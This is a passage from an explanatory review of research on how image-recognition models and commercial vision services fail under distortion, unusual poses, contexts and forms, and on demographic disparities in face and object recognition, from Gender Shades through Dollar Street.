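All these networks were research models, so their scores don't directly measure how well a commercial service performs. But a tester could send the same 75 versions to a service, as long as the service's labels can be matched to ImageNet's classes.

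### Why not train on noisy images?

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that training a model on images with one kind of noise helps it handle that noise well, but often does little for other distortions.

The researchers first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the volunteers then chose among 16 categories such as dog, chair and bottle. Across twelve kinds of distortion, the networks matched people only when the colours were removed or swapped. People did slightly better than the networks on low-contrast images and much better on noisy, blurred or rotated ones. As the images got worse, the networks' answers also became oddly skewed towards certain categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything,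 whereas people spread their guesses fairly evenly.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained only on clean colour photographs, and sometimes worse. The starkest failure involved two kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The results look much alike to a person, but a network trained on one was close to chance (one in sixteen) on the other.

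Training on a variety of distortions didn't solve this. Networks trained on eight distortions did well on all eight, but were only 11 to 14% accurate on a kind of noise the researchers had left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. So these networks had learned to tolerate particular distortions rather than changed pixels in general. A service that handles grain may still fail on speckle, and customers can't tell in advance which distortions its training covered.

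In *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested people and six image classifiers on pictures from ten categories of tool, altered in 17 ways. None of the alterations substantially impaired people, whose errors were mostly functional confusions, which presumably means mistaking a tool for one with a similar use. Nearly every classifier got worse under almost all of the alterations, often catastrophically. People's predictions of how the classifiers would perform resembled human errors more than the classifiers' actual errors. Someone who looks at a batch of photographs and finds them clear enough may therefore be badly wrong about how a service will classify them.

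Models trained on examples of the altered images improved but still made errors. The abstract calls the six classifiers "popular" but doesn't name them, so the results aren't evidence for or against any commercial service.

### Do people still do better?

By 2025, the best research models no longer trailed people on average, though results varied a lot around that average. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in the older tests. Many current models learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, foggy and badly compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such corruptions before, just as recognising ice chairs may show only that it has trained on pictures of them.

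Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that should be rare on the web. "Mosaic" rebuilds the photograph from small unrelated pictures of matching colour. "Vertical lines" redraws it in short, bent strokes, and "glitched" shifts strips of the image and its colour channels sideways. "Checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares. "Geometric shapes" and "stickers" cover much of the object with clutter. Nineteen students looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers also tested 58 vision models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five strengths of distortion. EVA-G is the research classifier with the highest overall score.

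| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
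| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

Overall, EVA-G beat the best person by 12 points, and both commercial models beat the average person. But the models' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, which cover the object or change its lighting. On the first three, which break up the object's edges and texture, the average person scored 55%, GPT-4o 51% and Gemini 39%. The average person would have beaten both commercial models on a benchmark with more mosaics and fewer stickers.

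Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% for the "best person" combines the best results of several people. Each row is based on about six students.

The models may succeed with stickers mostly without recognising the object. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the background that remains visible. A model that answers "boat" because there is water around the hidden object hasn't recognised the boat itself. People can use backgrounds too, but they may not find the useful part in 2.5 seconds.

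Li and colleagues also checked whether people and models fail on the same images. Their measure is κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images. If a model is right 70% of the time and a person 50%, e is 0.5, and if they match on 60% of images, κ is 0.2. The newer models' values ran up to about 0.45, similar to those for older models. The newer models had caught up with people in accuracy, but their errors had not become much more like people's.

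Training on the new distortions helped as much as Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest. One large model's score on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6% after training on images with the same six distortions. The original score therefore reflected a lack of training on these distortions more than any loss of information from the pictures.

LAION-C provides evidence on only two commercial products, both multimodal models from 2024 that OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Outsiders can't be sure that the six distortions were new to those models, and they can be even less sure about any model that either company trained after Li and colleagues put the images online.

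## What happens when an object appears in an unusual place, pose or form?

Image-recognition services can fail on sharp, well-lit photographs when the object is in an unusual place, at an unusual angle or made of an unusual material. Filters can't correct these errors, because the image itself isn't degraded. The correct label is usually clear when only the place or pose is unusual, as with a sheep in a kitchen or an upside-down bus. It is less clear when the form is unusual, because people can disagree about whether a human figure made of wire counts as a person.

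### Sheep without fields, fields without sheep

In 2018 Janelle Shane tried Microsoft's Azure service on photographs of green, treeless hills. She reported on her blog, AI Weirdness, that it tagged sheep each time she gave it a landscape of that type, though she could find none even after zooming in on every part.

Shane also collected examples of the opposite mistake, in which a program missed sheep that were there. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs and sheep painted orange as flowers. Goats that had climbed trees were labelled as birds or giraffes. Shane doesn't say which program mistook the indoor sheep for cats, so it may not have been Microsoft's. She mostly used a different program, NeuralTalk2, for the Twitter thread where she gathered more such examples.

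A service that finds sheep in empty fields may return "sheep" too readily, and one that misses sheep indoors may be bad at recognising sheep. If a single service makes both mistakes, its answer probably depends on the grass as well as the animal. Shane's post doesn't establish that any one program made both. It also gives no counts, so we can't tell how many indoor sheep the programs labelled correctly, and people share funny mistakes more than they share correct labels.

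### From cows on a beach to a measured error rate

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows and the top five labels Clarifai's service gave each one. For a cow in an alpine pasture, "cow", "pasture" and "grass" each scored 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third picture, also by the sea, had "mammal" and "two" among its labels but not "cow".

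Most of those labels are true, and "cow" might have been sixth on the list. Three pictures are too few to give an error rate. Clarifai's older vision models are probably being shut down, so it may be impossible to repeat the test.

The paper's measurements use pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. Camera traps suit the question well because the background hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a research network from Google, on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same places on different days, and on pictures from nine new places. The animals in all the pictures belonged to the same 15 classes, such as coyotes and bobcats.

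The network got 19.06% of pictures wrong at familiar places and 41.04% at new ones. When the researchers trained and tested on crops that showed only the animal and what was right behind it, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping more than halved both error rates, but the rate at new places was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so the wider scene can't be the whole explanation. A new place also brings different lighting, a different camera angle and sometimes a different make of camera, and cropping removes none of these differences.

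Some of the pictures are hard for anyone to identify. Biologists often work out what a blurred or half-hidden animal is by checking neighbouring frames, but the network was given only one frame. When Beery and colleagues used the network's most confident answer from each burst of frames, the error rate at new places fell from 41.04% to 34.53%. The gap between the error rates at familiar and new places is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

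A commercial service has presumably trained on far more than ten backgrounds, so there is little reason to expect its errors to double on a new one. The pictures are still used for this kind of test. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to evaluate a model across regions.

### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. At each position they ran an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and labels it. The detector missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it "chair" at one. Adding the elephant also affected the results for other objects. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it changed the label of a chair to "couch".

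The researchers measured this second effect on 29 images by counting the positions at which the pasted object changed the detection of anything already in the picture. Under a fairly loose rule for matching old boxes to new ones, this happened at 20.6% of positions. When they counted only the positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the disturbance therefore came from objects being partly hidden, which is a long-known problem for detectors, but the changes that occurred without any overlap are stranger. Neither figure counts how often a detector missed the pasted object itself, so the paper gives no rate for its most memorable failure.

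The detector may have missed the elephant in the living room because pasting leaves hard edges that ordinary photographs don't have, rather than because the combination is unlikely. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to a new spot within the same picture, which introduced no new kind of object, and still got errors, such as a cow's foot near a television being labelled a "remote".

Another of their trials shows that surrounding pixels can change a label. The detector YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box left the label unchanged. When the researchers also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". This is a single example, but the cat's own pixels were the same in every version.

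Their only commercial test was informal. They uploaded a couple of the altered pictures to the demonstration page for Google's service. Its text reader read the same sign as "dog bi" or "La Cop", depending on where they had pasted a keyboard, even though the keyboard was far from the sign both times.

Recent detectors can search for anything a user describes in words, but they still overlook objects. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used image-generation software to paint robots at random positions on the road, which should leave fewer hard edges than cutting and pasting. The researchers then ran Grounding DINO, one such detector, with the request "object on the street". Its misses clustered in particular regions of the picture. For this detector and others they tried, an object's location affected detection more than what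 the object was. An elephant near the ceiling may therefore go undetected partly because of its position in the frame, regardless of the room.

### Thirty objects at every angle

Computer graphics software can change an object's pose and nothing else, by turning a 3D model to any angle or moving it to any position before producing a picture. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles and ten were street objects such as traffic lights. The network was again Inception-v3, and the researchers used a plain background so that the scene could not help or mislead it.

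The network was right 83.23% of the time when it saw objects in ordinary upright views. When Alcorn and colleagues chose angles and positions at random, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. The artificial look of the pictures wasn't the problem, because the network did better on the upright views than on ImageNet photographs, where it was right 77.45% of the time.

The 3.09% is best read as the share of all possible poses that the network could classify correctly, not as an error rate for buses on a road. Random poses give an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one. They also vary the distance much more than the ordinary views did, so some objects must have been tiny or partly out of the frame. Alcorn and colleagues describe many, but not all, of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people.

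Small rotations also caused errors, and these are harder to dismiss. The researchers started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one angle or position at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees when they tipped the object forwards or backwards, and about 10 degrees when they turned it left or right. Few people would find the object harder to recognise after such a small rotation. However, these figures are close to worst cases, because they are based on the smallest harmful change in 100 tries and many of the starting poses were already odd.

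Other networks misclassified most of the same pictures. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet typically got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, which was trained on COCO instead of ImageNet, got 75.5% wrong. One plausible reason is that people rarely photograph a fire engine from underneath, so both datasets contain few such views.

If networks fail on unusual poses because their training images lack them, adding those poses should reduce the errors. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with added images of the 30 objects in unusual poses, and its typical error on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what one particular school bus looks like from below, but this helped very little with another bus. Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that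 training on one kind of image noise did little to improve recognition under another. However, one 3D model per class shows little of how buses vary, and Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that training on many more objects might work better.

None of these networks is a commercial service. The nearest evidence on commercial services comes from Temel and colleagues, who found in 2019 that Amazon's and Microsoft's services performed worst on overhead views.

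### Fifty thousand photographs taken to order

Graphics can't fully replace photographs of real objects in real rooms. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to take such photographs at home. Each worker's phone showed the name of an object, such as a chair, but no picture, because a picture might have steered people towards a particular kind. It then specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations for the object and one of three camera positions (above, to the side or at 45 degrees). An animated box on the screen, with labels such as "front" and "top", showed how to place the object. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000, which covered 313 kinds of object.

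Choosing the room at random makes this a controlled test. In ordinary photographs, the room is a clue to the object, so P(teapot | kitchen), the probability of a teapot given a kitchen, is higher than P(teapot), its probability in photographs generally. If software picks the room at random, the two are equal, and a model gains nothing by using the kitchen to guess "teapot". The same applies to rotation and camera position. The balance is only approximate, because some objects can't be balanced upside down, workers could be off by about 20 degrees, and some kinds of object still tend to come in particular colours.

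Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Later networks did better on both collections, but the gap remained large. According to the paper, each of the three controls lowered accuracy. The drop may also have other causes, since the ObjectNet photographs were taken with different cameras and show different examples of each object, often among household clutter.

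In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) raised an objection based on clutter. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, but an ObjectNet photograph often shows several, and a network gets credit only for naming the labelled one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the classes the two datasets share, and gave the networks only what was inside. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

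Those 20 to 30 points are measured against Borji's own scores on the whole photographs, so they shouldn't be subtracted from the original drop. His scores were lower than the ones Barbu and colleagues had published, possibly because he didn't combine answers from several altered copies of each image. Compared with the published scores, cropping gained 10 to 15 points, which leaves a drop of roughly 25 to 35. His first analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), had put the gain at about 10. A separate team used his boxes in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) and also found a solid improvement. Borji concluded that ObjectNet was still hard for the networks, and that even a gain of 25 points on the best published results wouldn't close the gap.

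A crop also gives the network help that it wouldn't have in use, because a person has already found the object. The score on crops is closer to a measure of whether the network can recognise a banana. A customer who uploads a picture of a kitchen and wants the banana identified would get results closer to the score on whole photographs.

Researchers also disagree about how hard the photographs are for people. Barbu and colleagues say a small percentage of the viewpoints, rotations and objects are difficult for humans. Borji looked through the collection and thought that a large number of the images were, and that the same ones tended to be hard for people and models. He calls this part of his work somewhat anecdotal, so it doesn't settle how much of the remaining drop in accuracy people would share.

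### Wire people, odd cars

Objects in unusual forms are the closest match to the ice chair. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (Borji, 2023) presents a set of 8,060 pictures in 36 categories, including drawings, clip art, objects made of unusual materials and some pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 2. Borji first tested ten research networks, which were right on about 30% of the pictures on average. The best was right on about 60%. The networks often failed on drawings and unusual objects.

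He then tested commercial services on some everyday categories that ImageNet lacks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each company's service got right under his rules.

| Category | Pictures | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 289 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| People | 1,217 | 27.4 | about 16 |
| Cars | 539 | 25.8 | no result |
| Cats | 407 | 54.8 | no result |
| Giraffes | 138 | 65.9 | no result |

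MediaPipe, a free face detector from Google that is separate from its paid service, found 50.5% of the faces.

For faces, people and cars, a service had to draw a box in the right place. For faces, the overlap between its box and the correct one had to be at least half of the total area the two covered. Borji checked the boxes by eye and found that in most of the mistakes the service had missed the face completely. The low scores therefore weren't mainly caused by boxes that failed because they included someone's hair and shoulders.

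The rules for labels were lenient. "Vehicle" and "taxi" counted as correct for cars, and "mammal" and "animal" counted as correct for cats. Microsoft's service returned "cat" or "Persian cat" for only 104 of the 407 cat pictures (about 26%), and "giraffe" for 22% of the giraffe pictures. As in the invented example of a cat labelled "mammal 0.97", the score depends on which labels count, and here the choice doubles or triples it.

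The score for people is harder to interpret because the category includes figures made of wire, clay and matches. Borji sensibly accepted "sculpture", "doll" and "snowman" from Microsoft's service. But a service that returns nothing for a wire figure hasn't necessarily failed to apply the concept of a person. A security company that wants to count the people in a building, for example, wouldn't want statues included. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a service fails to recognise an odd-looking car in a plain photograph.

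*DASH* (2025) reports similar cases from a manual check of an object detector. The detector missed cartoon mice, plush mice and coloured eggs, giving them all confidence scores below 0.1. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't give a rate for such misses. The eggs are the clearest failure, since a coloured egg is still an egg.

Borji also sent the tagging services 576 especially odd pictures, including hybrid animals, illusions, camouflaged objects and things built from Lego. Microsoft's service returned no tag that matched the answer key for 53.6% of them, and Google's returned none for 60.1%. A single match counted as a success, but the paper doesn't describe any step for merging synonyms, and the most common tag in the key was "camouflage", which describes the picture more than the thing in it.

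All of these results depend on how Borji chose the pictures. He describes the collection as a guide to average performance, but he also writes that he favoured odd items, and he searched for them with phrases such as "odd helmet". The 25.8% for cars therefore doesn't estimate how often Microsoft's service would find a car in a street photograph.

The evidence on human performance is weak too. Three annotators saw each picture with its label and marked the label correct or incorrect. They agreed with every label. That shows the labels are reasonable, but accepting a suggested label such as "rabbit" is much easier than thinking of it unprompted. Borji calls the categories very easy for humans. This is true of cats in general, but the annotation doesn't show that people would recognise the cats in these pictures without the label.

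The paper's paragraph on cows also mistakenly repeats the one on cats word for word after its heading, including the total of 407 pictures and the score of 54.8%, so the paper contains no result for cows. The counts for cats add up to 55.3%, not the stated 54.8%. These errors don't overturn the large differences, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on newer versions of the services.

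### Pictures chosen because a model failed

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose only photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, whereas Borji included easy pictures as well as hard ones.

The selection was strict. For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted it if either version classified any crop correctly or gave "dragonfly" a confidence above 15%. That left 8,925 photographs. They then kept at most 15 examples of each type of confusion so that no single type dominated, which left 1,452. From these they picked 80 clear photographs by hand.

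Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs in this collection because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so its near-zero score is uninformative. They estimate that the graduate students who built the collection would get about 90% right. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got only about 2%, although ordinary networks score 90% or more on normal photographs from these classes. Different networks evidently share many weaknesses. One seems to be reliance on backgrounds, since the researchers noticed that networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

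But the 2% accuracy applies only to the photographs left after filtering, not to dragonfly photographs in general. The filter had removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs before anyone picked the final 80, and a network could do well on all the removed ones and still score 2% on what was left. ObjectNet is better evidence of how much accuracy falls when place and pose vary, because the researchers chose the rooms and rotations before testing any network on the pictures. ImageNet-A is better for finding the kinds of photograph that many networks get wrong.

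Clutter affects ImageNet-A too. For his 2023 paper, Borji took the 393 pictures from 11 of its classes and cropped them to the object. Accuracy rose in every class, even though the crops were small and coarse.

On the uncropped versions of those 393 pictures, the best of his networks was right about 40% of the time. It had been trained on billions of social-media images, with their hashtags as labels, before being trained on ImageNet. The rise from 2% to 40% suggests that much of the weakness on ImageNet-A came from narrow training, though the two figures are for different selections of pictures. The 40% result comes from a 2018 network, as does the most recent of Barbu and colleagues' ObjectNet results, and neither describes the models on sale in 2026.

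High scores by newer models would also need careful interpretation, because both collections have been public since 2019 and the models may have trained on them. Barbu and colleagues prohibit training on ObjectNet, and they put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that people can spot copies in training data.

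## Do services work equally well for all people and places?

An object that is ordinary for millions of people can be rare in a company's training images. A sleeping mat is a more ordinary object than a wire giraffe, but a training collection may hold few photographs of either. Faces that are common in some populations can also be rare in training images. Testers look for such gaps by comparing results between groups, as Chen and colleagues did in HAPI.

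### 1,270 portraits from six parliaments

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three services could tell women from men. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits, compared with 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government collection of faces from 2015.

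In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the gender features of Microsoft, Face++ and IBM on the portraits. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service labelled with the wrong gender.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
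| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall error rate is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the portraits, so it depends heavily on who is in the collection. Lighter-skinned men make up 59.4% of IJB-A. If each group had the same share of the portraits as it has in IJB-A, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, even with the same error rate for each group.

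The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. The totals add up only if the figures are the share of women whom the service labelled male, so the paper seems to have swapped the names of two measures. The typical mistake was to label a woman as a man, and a "female" label was fairly reliable. Of the faces that Face++ labelled female, 98.9% were women.

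Dark skin alone can't explain the errors, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men but misclassified a third of darker-skinned women as men. A service would produce this pattern if it labelled most dark-skinned faces "male" when its classification was uncertain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin type may correlate with face shapes or gender presentations that were less common in the training images.

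"Gender Shades" also considered photograph quality, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. The 437 South African portraits were consistent and showed people of many skin types. On these, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but if the service had the same error rate for them, the chance of it making no mistakes would be less than 1 in 1,000.

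None of the companies explained whether "female" referred to sex or to gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru checked the services' answers against labels based on names, titles such as "Mr", and appearance. A few of these labels may be wrong, but that can't explain an error rate of one in three.

### Three companies improve, and Amazon objects

The three companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public, and all soon released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test with the same portraits on 21 August 2018, which added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-analysis company. The table shows the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each service labelled as men.

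| Service | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The improvement at Microsoft and Face++ shows that the portraits of darker-skinned women had contained enough information for more accurate classification. The services may have improved less on other photographs, because a company could have used the description in *Gender Shades* to collect the portraits and tune its model to them.

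IBM published its own version of the test, with an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini accepted whichever gender had the higher score. Neither figure is wrong, but a customer who used IBM's threshold would have had to decide what to do with the unlabelled faces.

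Amazon disputed the result in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, the company's general manager for AI, objected that facial analysis, which estimates features such as gender or a smile, is separate from facial recognition, which matches one face to another. This distinction is correct, and an error rate for gender labels doesn't measure errors in matching. But Amazon also sold gender labels, and the 31.4% error rate applies to those.

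In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms, which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. These results don't settle whether Amazon's service has the same problem because, according to AWS, it could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

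Wood's objection about confidence thresholds is weaker. He complained that the researchers hadn't stated their threshold and pointed to the 99% that AWS recommends, but AWS recommends that figure to police for matching faces. Applying it to gender labels would probably have lowered Amazon's error rate in the same way as IBM's, by leaving out doubtful faces. Police didn't necessarily follow the advice either. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, who told Gizmodo that the office neither set nor used a threshold.

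Wood's stronger objection was that Amazon had updated the service in November 2018, after the test. AWS had tried the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. It published neither the images nor the error rates, so outsiders couldn't check the result. AWS also ran photographs from parliamentary websites through the service, but only to test face matching. It therefore gave no figure comparable with the 31.4%.

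Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, whether it matches faces or only describes them. She added that even a perfectly accurate system could be used for mass surveillance. AI researchers from universities and companies then signed an open letter, which MIT Technology Review covered in *AI researchers ask Amazon to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement*.

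In June 2020, during protests in the United States over racial injustice, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law governed the technology. These decisions restricted who could use the products but did not change their accuracy. Microsoft's gender estimates and IBM's service are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on either.

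Efforts to fix a gap can also cause harm. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that even well-intentioned audits can hurt the people they are meant to protect, especially when the data are as sensitive as faces. IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by collecting a more varied set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use.

### Finding the face first

Raji and Buolamwini left out any photograph in which a service found no face, so their error rates don't include failures to detect a face.

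*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested face detection by Amazon, Microsoft and Google between 19 and 29 May 2021. The study took 66,662 photographs from four public collections and applied ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to each photograph at all five severity levels. Each service received 5,066,312 images, including the originals, and the experiment cost $17,507.55.

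The collections didn't record where every face was, so the researchers used each service's answer for the clean photograph as the reference. The error is 0 if the service finds the same number of faces in the corrupted version as in the clean one, and 1 otherwise. An error rate of 10% means that the count changed in one corrupted image out of ten. To check this rough measure, the researchers drew boxes by hand around the faces in 772 images. They found that errors in the face count correlated closely (0.91) with a standard measure of whether the boxes were in the right place.

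But if a service misses a woman's face in both the clean photograph and the noisy one, the count stays the same, so the measure records no error. The service could therefore appear most reliable for a group whose faces it often overlooks.

One of the collections, Facebook's Casual Conversations, consists of videos of actors who gave their own age and gender. The error rate there was 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. (The paper's summary chart shows the rate for darker skin as about 25% higher, but these two rates differ by only about 14%.) The rate was 9.6% for men and 8.9% for women, and the likelihood of an error rose by about 2.3% with every ten years of age. Lighting mattered far more than any of these, with an error rate of 12.5% in dim scenes and 7.8% in bright ones.

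Age had a larger effect in some of the other collections. In one set of everyday scenes from Google, Amazon's error rate was 145% higher for the oldest people than for the youngest group in the comparison. Error rates were slightly higher for men than for women in three of the four collections, with no significant difference in the fourth.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three research detectors and a stricter measure, which also compares the positions of the boxes. Across six detectors and four collections, noise disturbed the results more for men in 19 of the 24 comparisons between women and men and more for women in 4, and one showed no difference. Detection was less stable for older people than for middle-aged people in every comparison. It was also less stable for darker-skinned people with all six detectors, though only one collection,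 Casual Conversations, had labels for skin type. The disparities were no smaller in the companies' services than in the research detectors, whose makers had taken no steps to make them fair.

The 2022 paper almost certainly reuses the commercial services' answers from the first paper's run in May 2021 rather than testing the services again. Both papers use the same images, and their costs match to the cent.

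The services did worse on men here but worse on women in *Gender Shades*. These results are compatible because finding a face and labelling its gender are different tasks, and a model can find a woman's face and then label it "male". Dooley and colleagues suggest that long hair may make a woman's head take up more of the picture and so be easier to find, but they had no data to test this.

In the 2021 study, Amazon's gender label differed from the self-reported gender of 9.1% of the actors on clean frames from Casual Conversations, and of 21.6% on corrupted frames. For zoom blur the rate was 61%. Guessing between two genders would be wrong only half the time, so the 61% probably includes images in which the service found no face. The 9.1% is an average over all skin types and comes from different pictures than the 2018 test, so it can't show whether Amazon had closed the gap found that year.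 There appears to be no more recent independent test of that gap.

### Women in Congress and a thermometer

A service can treat people unequally even when all its labels are correct. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial services on photographs of members of the US Congress and on pictures these politicians had posted on Twitter. Photographs of women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as photographs of men. After people checked the labels, the study concluded that correct labels could still be biased, because a service returns only a few of the many labels that are true of an image. For example, a senator in a portrait has both a hairstyle and a profession, but the service may return a label for only one of them.

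Testers can't detect this from an accuracy score, because each label counts as correct when checked alone. They have to compare how often a kind of label appears for each group. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, if women and men dress or pose differently, though official portraits leave less room for this than pictures from Twitter.

Schwemmer and colleagues also found that the services recognised women in pictures at substantially lower rates than men. Dooley and colleagues measured how much noise changed an answer, not whether the answer for the clean photograph was right, so the two findings need not conflict.

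False labels can do more direct harm. In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, reported on two photographs of people holding handheld thermometers. Google's service labelled the thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned person's hand and "electronic device" in a light-skinned person's. Because the photographs differed in more than skin colour, a further test altered only the hand, adding a salmon-coloured overlay to the skin. The label changed from "gun" to "monocular".

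The overlay is better evidence than the original pair because the thermometer and the background stayed the same, although it also flattened the shading of the hand. As a single picture, it shows that the colour of a hand could tip the service towards "gun", but not how often that happened. Google apologised, reported that its service had mistaken objects for firearms across a range of skin tones, and denied any systematic bias. It also adjusted the confidence scores for firearm labels, which can keep a label from reaching customers even if the model still confuses thermometers with guns.

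### Soap in Nepal and soap in Britain

Where people live can affect accuracy even when nobody is in the picture. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook used photographs from Dollar Street, a collection that a team of photographers made in 264 homes in 54 countries to show how people live at different incomes. They selected 20,455 photographs of 117 kinds of object, such as soap, stoves, beds and toothbrushes. In February 2019 they tested the services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, along with a research network trained on a public collection from the Chinese company Tencent.

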